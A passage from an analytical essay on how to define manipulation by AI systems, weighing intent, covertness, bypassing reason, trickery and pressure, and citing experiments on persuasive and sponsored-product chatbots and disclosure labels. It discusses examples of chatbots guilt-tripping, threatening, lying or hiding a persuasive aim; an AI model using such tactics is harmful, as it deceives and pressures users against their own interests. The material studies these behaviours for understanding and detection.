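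Tarsney thinks putting "as if" in front of "intentionally" doesn't help much, because someone still has to decide which incentives the system appears to be pursuing. A system could push people consistently in one direction without appearing to pursue any coherent set of incentives. For example, a shopping chatbot might flatter some customers, frighten others and give sound advice to most, with no pattern that any simple objective would explain. If its customers still end up buying more insurance than they need, the as-if definition may not cover its behavior.

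Requiring intent can also create a gap in the law. Ashton describes the offence of spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they go through, to mislead the market about supply or demand. The offence requires intent, so if a trading algorithm learns to do the same thing and courts hold that algorithms cannot intend anything, it is unclear whether an offence has taken place, let alone who committed it.

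One reply is that the tests above rely on experiments rather than access to a machine's mind, and experiments are often easier to run on software than on people. Another is that the results are useful. Tarsney grants in a footnote that, given a theory of intentions, whether a system has them is an empirical question, and that the answer may help predict its behaviour. A system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that misleads people by accident. For instance, if the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment had been only a side effect, screening them out would probably have been enough.

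These replies show why a developer should test for intent, but they don't show that intent belongs in the definition. The customer who bought too much insurance needs as much protection from the incoherent chatbot as from a scheming one. However, a definition based on effects cannot separate the effects a system aims at from regular side effects, though it can exclude freak results by counting only what a message tends to do. For example, war reporting reliably distresses readers, but a news app that carries it is not manipulating them, even if the distress does them no good and plays no part in keeping them on the app. Without intent, a definition needs another way to exclude such cases, such as a test of whether readers would approve of the influence.

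### Recklessness and carelessness

Weaker mental conditions might avoid some of these problems. Marcia Baron suggests that people can manipulate others without intending to manipulate, as long as they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. For example, a man who sulks until his wife cancels her plans may never think of himself as manipulating her, but he wants her to stay at home and doesn't much mind how he gets her to do so.

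In criminal law, as Ashton explains, recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A chatbot would be reckless only if it were in some sense aware of the risk and the risk were unreasonable by an outside standard. A simple recommender that predicts only viewing time fails the first condition. A language model might meet it, since it can often describe the harm that a guilt trip could do to a lonely user. That knowledge may not affect its replies, however, which one could test by telling the model that a user is fragile and seeing whether it still pleads with them.

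The outside standard is harder to supply because someone has to rank possible harms by severity. Ashton also notes that even tiny risks add up when a machine repeats an action many times. If one guilt trip in 10,000 leads to serious distress, a person who tries it once takes a small risk. But a chatbot that does it 100,000 times will cause about ten such cases on average, and the chance that it causes none is less than one in 20,000. A standard applied to each conversation separately would not account for this cumulative risk.

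*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator does not choose a method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. This requires neither awareness of a risk nor an aim to make the target reason badly. Klenk's examples include a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager doesn't want the pupils to think badly about lunch, but has no interest in whether they think about it. Another example is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. Klenk counts both as manipulators. Many people would hesitate to call the politician one, because the voters heard good reasons and acted on them.

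*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues for a similar "indifference criterion" for AI and gives the example of a digital health assistant that tells a user they should be ashamed of the meal they just ordered. One could put the criterion in the same form as the earlier tests. Suppose the assistant can either shame the user or tell them that the meal contains most of a day's calories, and that its training rewards it when people order less. If the second message were made less informative but just as effective, and the assistant were still as likely to send it, then the assistant is indifferent to whether its influence reveals reasons.

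Any assistant trained only to reduce orders would probably fail this test, like Klenk's politician, even if it always sent accurate calorie counts because those happened to work best. The criterion would then rule out the training objective and everything the assistant said, without distinguishing the shaming message from the informative one. Developers could add a reward for giving users relevant facts, but they would need a way to score this, and an assistant might learn to score well without informing anyone.

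Carelessness and recklessness are easier to apply to the developers, and doing so doesn't require the AI system to have a mind. A company is indifferent in Klenk's sense if it trains a companion chatbot on session length alone and never asks whether the chatbot's replies give users any reason to stay. If the company has also read the experiments on training for user approval and still doesn't check for harm before going ahead, it may be reckless too.

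## Whether manipulation must be hidden

Many writers distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence by saying that manipulation is hidden. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of this view in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ware took manipulation to be influence whose target does not know or understand how it affects her.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that "manipulation is hidden influence." Their full definition is that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting them. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because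 the placement works outside their awareness, while a nutrition label is not manipulation because it works in full view.

They describe both persuasion and coercion as "forthright". People usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them, whereas people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden but explains why it is attractive. If a target knows about an influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what is wrong. If they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. In neither case does the influence seem to be manipulation.

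### Awareness and assent

Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows about it but does not assent is being coerced. Manipulation can then only happen to people who don't know about the influence, so covertness is probably a prerequisite.

This division misses some cases, because coercion in Wood's sense leaves the target only one acceptable option. Suppose a user recognises the companion app's plea as a tactic and resents it, but stays another ten minutes because leaving now feels cruel. The user knows about the influence and has not assented to it. But it isn't coercion either, because they could close the app and put up with feeling bad.

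Defining coercion as all unwelcome pressure would put a friend's sulking in the same category as armed robbery. If a user assented by staying, a robbery victim would also assent by handing over the wallet. Carroll and colleagues presumably wrote "meaningfully" to exclude that sort of assent. The definition then relies on that word, rather than on covertness, to separate persuasion from pressure.

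### What exactly is hidden

Carroll and colleagues don't specify what a person must be unaware of. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques from earlier work. It covers influence whose target is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. With AI systems, people can also be unaware of the influencer's aim or the system's presence. The table compares five cases.

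| Case | Influence | Mechanism | Aim | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | None |
| A video app openly tries to keep people watching | Open | Hidden | Open | Open |
| A shopping chatbot recommends a book without mentioning that the publisher paid | Open | Open | Hidden | Open |
| A chatbot posing as a human volunteer argues honestly for a candidate | Open | Open | Open | Hidden |
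| A teenager nags for a new phone | Open | Open | Open | None |

If manipulation requires the influence itself to be hidden, only the cafeteria manipulates anyone. This requirement seems too narrow for AI, since people who use a recommender or a chatbot usually know it affects their choices.

If a definition requires only that the mechanism be hidden, it covers the video app, but it may also cover nearly every other system that uses machine learning, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, even the designers of such systems don't fully understand them. An AI maths tutor would count as manipulating its pupils if nobody could explain how it chose their exercises. It would be more sensible to ask whether the psychological mechanism is hidden from the person being influenced. A viewer doesn't need to know how the app ranks videos, but it would help them to know that they are still watching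 a series only because of the hours they have already put in.

A hidden aim makes the paid recommendation manipulative, which seems right. It also makes a surprise party manipulative, because someone has to bring the guest of honour to the restaurant under a pretext. Susser and colleagues could accept that, since they say manipulation is sometimes justified.

The political chatbot has misled voters about what it is, and they can fairly complain about that, but they hear the same arguments a human volunteer would make and can weigh them the same way. For someone who believes that a companion is a real person in love with them, the fact that it is an AI system matters most. So whether it matters that a system hides being an AI depends on whether the target's reasons for acting require it to be human.

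### Influence in plain sight

The nagging teenager acts openly, yet many people would call nagging manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard for a target to miss. In a case Klenk borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, and he hides nothing from her.

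Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30 and has no plans to have children. She starts seeing advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why, and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. In another case, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up anger, and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away from the site more resentful of the left.

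Susser and colleagues suspect that cases like these are mostly failed attempts to hide something. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other fact, so someone who openly guilts others may be trying to manipulate them but has not succeeded. This describes a salesman whose flattery the customer sees through, but not Mike, who never tried to hide anything, or Zaire, whose knowledge did not protect her. A defender could say that Zaire understands advertising in general but not how it is affecting her at that moment. This may be true, but it makes the claim that manipulation must be hidden hard to refute, because almost anyone who gives in to pressure has failed to notice something about their own mind.

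Other philosophers argue that manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself. According to Radim Belohrad, a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. This covers Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting his ruin. But the teenager's parents know what the nagging is for, and a boy whose friends are pressing him to smoke knows what they want. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure the intention and make it deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that nagging and peer pressure don't obviously depend on deniability. For AI systems, both proposals also bring back the problem of intent, since a recommender that only predicts viewing time may have no intention to hide.

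Klenk objects more generally that, if manipulation must be hidden, an act is not manipulation when the target notices the influence. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what colleagues will think of the car, and the customer happens to notice the tactic. Klenk finds it odd that whether the salesman's act counts as manipulation should depend on the customer's luck. The thesis also suggests that victims can prevent manipulation by paying attention and are partly to blame when they don't. And it gives governments a reason to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

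The objection about luck is weaker than it looks. Whether a poisoner has committed murder also depends on whether the victim notices the taste, and nobody concludes that diners have a duty to check their food. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, and that the attempt is bad enough. Klenk says they reject the weaker view that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but they call attempted covertness central to manipulation and reserve only the word "succeeded" for cases where the target remains unaware. This reply doesn't address Janice's case.

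Klenk concludes that manipulation is sometimes hidden, but that the manipulator is always careless about whether the influence reveals reasons. Franklin and colleagues expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average, so they would keep covertness as a proxy for manipulation while watching for cases where the proxy fails, such as guilt trips. This approach seems reasonable for a regulator, provided that someone can measure covertness.

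### Asking people what they noticed

Carroll and colleagues see two problems with measuring covertness by asking users whether they were aware of what the system was doing. Users may be wrong about how the system works, and people tend to say yes when asked whether something happened (acquiescence bias). They suggest instead measuring how well people understand a system, for instance by having them predict what it will do. This would also be difficult with something as complex as a recommender.

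*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) partly avoids the problem. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

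The follow-up question helps check whether people who reported bias had actually noticed it. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did named the promoted books correctly about 80% of the time. In the search group, people who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Some of them presumably reported bias because the question suggested it.

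A "no" is harder to interpret. Before using a persuasive chatbot, another group was warned that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label. The group still scored only 35.1% on identifying the promoted books, with anyone who reported no bias counted as zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have thought of sponsorship as bias by the chatbot. If so, people can score low despite having all the relevant information, because they understood the question differently.

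People can also misremember whether a chatbot was labeled. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 29.5% of the people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot later said they had seen a label.

### Would it still work if people knew?

Another approach is to tell people about the influence and see whether it still works. This follows a suggestion by the philosopher Alan Strudler, who thinks influence is manipulative if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He offers this as a sufficient condition, so influence that still works after disclosure may be manipulative for some other reason, as Mike's guilt trip would be. It is also doubtful whether everything that meets the condition is manipulation. A tutor may give a nervous pupil a hard problem without saying that it is hard,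 and the plan works only if the pupil doesn't know.

The effect of disclosure depends on what people are told. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human expert, and some read nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups, even though 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

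Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of disclosure in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Support rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. A third group was also told that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion without revealing this, and was shown the instructions. Support in that group rose by 6.3 points.

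The plain notice probably had no effect because it gave people no new information. In every group, about 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI, with or without the label. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. That requirement addresses the one kind of concealment that was absent from this experiment, and it does not require disclosure of the chatbot's aim. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal all at once, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

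By Strudler's standard, then, about half of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand (2026), weakens that reading. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants saw a short warning that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning did not say that the chatbot they were about to use would do so. It alone cut the change in people's views by about 46%. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which way the chatbot would push them, and this made no significant difference.

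The warning made people harder to persuade without telling them anything about the particular chatbot. They may have sensibly discounted its evidence because it might have been presenting that evidence selectively, in which case the unwarned participants had relied on a false impression of balance. But they may also have become wary of everything the chatbot said, true or not. In one experiment the chatbot used either facts or emotional appeals, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across the conditions and topics they tested. A test that separates persuasion from manipulation should treat facts and emotional appeals differently. The decisive experiment would give the same warning to people about to talk to an accurate and balanced chatbot. If the warning also halved how far they changed their views, the test would be measuring suspicion rather than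 manipulation.

Disclosure had much less effect in the bookshop. With the warning and the labels, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2% without them, and the drop was not statistically significant. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one, so disclosure removed at most about a sixth of the increase from active persuasion. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and when they learned afterwards which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The covertness thesis and the disclosure test therefore disagree about the unlabelled chatbot. Its influence was largely hidden, because few people noticed what it was doing, but most of that influence would have remained if it had been disclosed.

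Hiding the influence made it less effective. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people who reported bias fell to 14.6%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%, probably because the chatbot had to push those books less hard to stay unnoticed. A company that cared only about sales would have done better to let the chatbot promote them openly.

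Anthropic uses a version of the disclosure test in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects the person to be upset on finding out, it should treat this as a red flag for manipulation. Anthropic calls this a heuristic and leaves the rest to the model's understanding of human ethics. The heuristic doesn't depend on whether the influence would still work once disclosed, so it avoids the problem of general suspicion, but its result depends on how people react. The British participants who read the chatbot's instructions rated it 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, but they were barely angry, with an average below 2 out of 7. A model that considered only whether people would be upset might have missed that case, though its instructions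 to hide the goal should have made it uncomfortable about sharing what it was doing. When a chatbot nags, there is nothing left to disclose, because the user can already see the influence and is already upset by it.

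## Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The target of nagging notices it and gives in anyway, so a definition that covers nagging has to consider how influence works on people. Most commonly, manipulation is said to bypass a person's reasoning, and recent work on AI still relies on this idea. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" rational deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past scrutiny. Developers can't do much with either description without an explanation of what counts as bypassing reasoning.

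### What counts as bypassing

Taken literally, bypassing someone's reasoning means changing what they do without any input from their deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal message urging people to drink Coke, which makes them buy one without ever noticing the message. Hypnosis and conditioning, as most people imagine them, would work the same way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that their real effects are almost certainly much weaker. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of manipulation that engages motives the target isn't conscious of having.

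By this standard, none of the ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya is manipulation. If he makes her feel guilty or threatens to sulk, she still considers the guilt or the threat when deciding what to do. A companion app's plea doesn't qualify either, because the user has to read and understand it before it can have any effect. A chatbot that communicates only in writing may hardly be able to manipulate anyone in this sense.

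On a looser reading, any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation counts. This includes guilt trips, but also the pictures of smokers' lungs and the smart interview clothes that caused trouble for earlier definitions. Much moral argument counts too. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone hit her, for example, is appealing at least as much to feeling as to fact. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define psychological manipulation in a similarly broad way, as influence through mental processes other than understanding. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects that this definition would include flirtatiously asking someone out on a date.

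Emotions can arguably be rational. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens a smoker could count as engaging their reason. Guilt and jealousy are also sometimes sensible responses. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding which emotional appeals are rational, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Klenk raises another problem, unrelated to emotion. People often accept testimony because they trust the source, without consciously working through the evidence. If that counts as bypassing reason, a patient who takes a pharmacist's word for the right dose has been manipulated. A large share of the accurate answers people get from chatbots would also count as manipulation.

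### Making reasoning worse

Several philosophers hold that manipulation works against reason without claiming that it bypasses reason altogether. According to Jason Hanna, at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo (2025) goes further, arguing that manipulators use the target's ability to respond to reasons. They interfere with this ability so that the target either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

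This explains why the smoking pictures seem acceptable. Smokers already have a good reason to stop, and the pictures help them give it proper weight. The case of the interview clothes is less clear, since they may lead the interviewer to give appearances more weight than they deserve.

Renzo's point about wrong reasons applies to people who are manipulated into doing what they should. Suppose a user has a suspicious mole, and a chatbot gets him to see a doctor by telling him that his late mother would be ashamed of him for waiting. He should go, but his mother's imagined shame has little to do with why he should.

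The Stanford entry's main question about these accounts is which reasons they refer to. Imagine a man who wrongly believes that his blood pressure tablets are dangerous. A chatbot frightens him with a vivid description of a stroke, and he takes the tablets even though he still thinks they will harm him. The fear has brought him closer to doing what he has most reason to do given the facts, but further from what he has most reason to do given his beliefs. Moral and self-interested reasons can also conflict. A chatbot that dwells on the risk to a user's career may help her see what is best for her but make her less likely to report a fraud. A developer who wanted to test whether a chatbot makes people reason worse would first have to decide which of these reasons to use as the standard.

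### Trickery

On trickery accounts, manipulation is influence that puts someone in a faulty mental state. The fault can be a false belief, as in deception, or an unsuitable desire or emotion. In an influential 1996 version, Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters in the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

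Noggle's account permits non-rational influence that moves people towards the ideal. One example, which he calls "non-rational counselling", is describing a famine vividly so that a listener gives the suffering its due weight. Barnhill tests the account on pairs of similar cases. A seller who bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make buyers keener is manipulating them, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window is not manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

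Barnhill also uses the cookie example to object to a narrower account by Claudia Mills, in which a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The seller of the house isn't offering the buyers any reasons. Barnhill prefers Noggle's account, but adds a condition about the target's self-interest.

Supporters of trickery accounts disagree about what standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle in 1996 and Mills use the influencer's own view, while Hanna argues for an objective standard. Two versions of Barnhill's story about Janice's cancelled trip show the difference. In the version Klenk discusses, her father Mike sincerely believes she ought to feel guilty. In Barnhill's paper, Mike's real objection is the cost, and he plays on her parents' fear for her safety to make her feel more guilt than he thinks she should. Judged by Mike's own view, only the second Mike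 is a manipulator, but both are if Janice's guilt is excessive by an objective standard.

The influencer's view is an awkward standard for AI, because a recommender that predicts viewing time has no opinion about how guilty anyone should feel. A chatbot can at least produce one, so a tester could describe the user's situation to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether guilt would be appropriate. If the model answered no but then induced guilt in that user, it would have violated a standard it can state. But this would only test consistency. A model that wrongly answered yes and then induced guilt would pass, much like the sincere Mike.

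An objective standard doesn't depend on what the system thinks, but someone then has to decide, for example, how much guilt is appropriate. Such judgments are fairly easy for beliefs, which one can often check against the facts, and much harder for emotions. An objective standard also counts honest mistakes as manipulation unless the definition includes a further condition. It would cover a chatbot that mistakenly gives a user a faulty belief about a museum's opening hours, which nobody would call manipulation.

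### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve trickery. When a teenager nags for a phone, the parents may badly want the nagging to stop without having any false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. Other accounts therefore treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion.

Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in a 1986 book about informed consent. They describe a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because this seems likely to improve their relationship. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. They count such in-between cases as manipulation.

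Few of these writers think that all manipulation is pressure, since a skilful liar can manipulate without it. Mild pressure probably isn't always manipulation either. A customer who threatens to take their business elsewhere unless the garage finishes a repair by Friday is applying pressure, but most people would consider it fair.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure in a single definition, under which people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness that will make them unable to resist. In one of his cases, which Barnhill retells, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He accuses her of manipulating him into staying at home, and she admits it at once. She hasn't deceived him, but she is using his desire for sex to change his plans. The definition excludes the garage case because the customer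 is relying on the owner's ordinary interest in keeping customers, which is not a weakness.

An "either/or" definition fits more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for both. In his 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both lead the target to make a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty mental state, while pressure leads them to akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best. The patient who still thinks it would be better to refuse the drug, but gives in to escape the doctor's displeasure, has acted akratically.

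The Stanford entry leaves open whether this account of pressure is convincing, and cites doubts raised by Shlomo Cohen. One difficulty is that people often give in to pressure reasonably. The patient may decide that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking an unnecessary pill, and the parents may decide that peace at home is worth the price of a phone. If so, neither has acted against their own judgement, and the Mistake Account would have to deny that anyone manipulated them. Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases only resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees.

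### A definition for language agents

A developer checking a chatbot can do without a unified theory, and a list joined by "or" may be exactly what they need. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, supplied one for systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets these conditions:

1. The human registers something from the system.
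2. The human responds in a way that
   - (a) benefits the system, and
   - (b) results from at least one of three causes: something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or the human is under pressure because the system will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

In an invented exchange, a woman tells the chatbot of a language-learning app that she wants to cancel her subscription because she hasn't practised her Spanish for two months. The chatbot replies that she would be throwing away 200 days of work, and that it will tell her study group she has given up if she cancels. She keeps the subscription.

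She read the reply, so she registered it. Her response benefits the chatbot if training rewarded it for every customer who stayed. If training rewarded it only for answering billing questions accurately, it gained nothing from her decision, and Kenton and colleagues would regard the reply as an error. They include the benefit condition to pick out systematic manipulation that the system's objective encourages. They argue that it is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator, but that developers usually know their system's objective.

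Literal bypassing is not the cause, because she understood the reply and thought about it. A faulty mental state is a plausible cause. Her 200 days of work are in the past whether she stays or leaves, so if she based her decision on them, she gave too much attention to something that should not have counted. Pressure is also plausible, because the chatbot has threatened her with an embarrassing message to her friends.

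But her response also has to *result* from one of these causes. If writing to the chatbot reminded her that she is going to Madrid in the spring, and she would have stayed whatever it replied, then it did not manipulate her, even though its words were the same. Nobody can tell from a transcript why she stayed. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt did not explain why people stayed, so unwarranted guilt can't be what makes the companion's plea manipulative under this definition.

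Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It can include frightening pictures about smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that work by making the listener briefly believe something false. They suggest that some entertainment might not count as manipulation if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. For the other cases, like a security team, they would rather know about every instance, even a beneficial one. They leave open whether manipulation is always wrong.

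That attitude makes sense for a monitor that flags conversations for a person to review, but less sense for a training penalty. If a storytelling chatbot lost reward whenever replies that met the definition moved a reader to tears or misled one about who the murderer was, it would learn to tell dull stories.

### Judging the message instead of the response

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by what a system produces, which avoids the problem of finding out why someone responded as they did. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. The language app's reply could therefore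 be manipulative even if the woman cancelled anyway.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as giving more weight to losses than to equal gains. People need them for everyday decisions, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite research suggesting that intuition sometimes leads to better decisions than careful analysis. A message that relies on a heuristic is therefore manipulative only if it is likely to make the decision worse. This condition excludes much harmless influence, but it again raises the question of which reasons should influence a good decision.

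El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that helps with the ambiguity of "bypassing". Reason-bypassing influence operates outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. Reason-countering influence triggers emotions or desires that the person is conscious of and that conflict with what the person has concluded. The companion's plea could count as reason-countering, a label that can apply even if the user was thinking.

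The "mechanisms" in the title are six ways in which a system can persuade, each linked to features that a developer can look for:

| Mechanism | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user's emotions |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Speaking as "I", simulated feelings |
| Personalisation | Remembering earlier conversations, adapting to the user's views |
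| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, misrepresented identity |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, scapegoating |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, cherry-picking |

Most of these can also serve rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, for example, because someone with a history of burnout should hear different arguments for taking a holiday than someone without that history. They are warier of rapport, since a system that behaves as if it cared about the user may give the false impression that it has feelings. The list also includes "manipulative strategies", which is odd because the list is meant to explain manipulation.

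The approach focuses on *process harm*, which is damage to a person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. *Outcome harm* is any bad result that follows. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that outcomes are hard to judge in advance. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. Persuasion by honest argument can also end badly, as when someone with good evidence gives a child a nutritious meal containing an ingredient the child is allergic to.

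Even so, judging an output requires knowing something about its audience. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical language the listener can't understand would be "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". The same page of statistics might therefore be an honest argument to an epidemiologist but manipulation to a worried parent who can't follow them. Akbulut and colleagues, who build their experiments on this framework, add a condition about the target's mind, which is that manipulation induces what Noggle calls a faulty mental state.

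### Logics of manipulation

None of these definitions is mathematically formal. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) gives a formal definition in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for notions such as knowledge and belief. It defines manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from them.

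In simplified notation, let *D_s p* mean that a seller deliberately brings it about that *p*, let *A_b p* mean that a buyer's actions bring about *p*, and let *K_b p* mean that the buyer knows that *p*. If *p* stands for the buyer having bought the product, the seller manipulates the buyer when

*D_s* (*A_b p* ∧ ¬*K_b D_s A_b p*).

In words, the seller deliberately gets the buyer to buy the product and deliberately keeps the buyer from knowing that the seller did this on purpose. Leturc and Bonnet's example is an online seller who tells a buyer to trust the quality of the product and adds that the buyer is free to check. The buyer can't tell whether the seller is building trust to get a sale, because everything the buyer knows also fits a seller with no such plan. If the seller does have this plan, the buyer doesn't know about it, and the formula is true.

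The formula contains nothing about *how* the seller gets the customer to buy, so the product might be excellent and the trust well deserved. Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion has the same gap. It requires that one person deliberately gets another to do something deliberately, and makes sure the other knows this. They explain coercion as influence "by means of pressure", but no symbol in the formula stands for pressure. A friend who openly persuades someone to read a novel by describing what is good about it would satisfy the formula.

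*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, by Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), comes closer by including the target's reasoning. In their example, John has back pain, and a bot tells him that a drug will cure it without causing dependency, though the bot knows the drug is addictive. John is "optimistically rational", meaning he picks an action whose best outcome, as he sees it, is at least as good as that of any alternative. Bonnet and colleagues prove that the bot has influenced his choice if it convinces him that taking the drug is good and that nothing else is, while knowing that he reasons this way and can take the drug. His wife Ann later stops him by hiding the pills, which changes his options instead of his beliefs.

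Their logic describes lying better than it describes guilt-tripping. Actions in it can change what John believes and what he can do, but not how good or bad each course of events is for him. The bot cannot make him ashamed of his pain or give him a craving. The logic can therefore represent the bot persuading John through his reasoning, but not influence that bypasses it. Bonnet and colleagues leave emotions to future work. Argumentation theory has a similar focus. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) models agents that may deceive one another in a debate, and how detecting deception affects their trust.

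Economists have modelled the target's reasoning in more detail. In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), the target has their own picture of what causes what, and a persuader tries to change it by disclosing truthful data. The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes the main example, a worker who thinks education and salary are causally linked when both depend on IQ, which the worker hasn't considered. The persuader can correct the mistake by revealing further variables. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that it is easier to convince people that a causal link exists than that it doesn't. Their model covers what the target thinks about the world, but a definition of manipulation also needs a model of what happens inside the target.

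### Through reasons or round them

A causal diagram of the user's decision could provide a formal definition of bypassing reason. In the simplest diagram, one arrow runs from the chatbot's message to the user's view of the reasons for and against a choice, and another runs from that view to the choice. A separate route runs from the message to the choice through everything else that affects it, such as irritation or habit.

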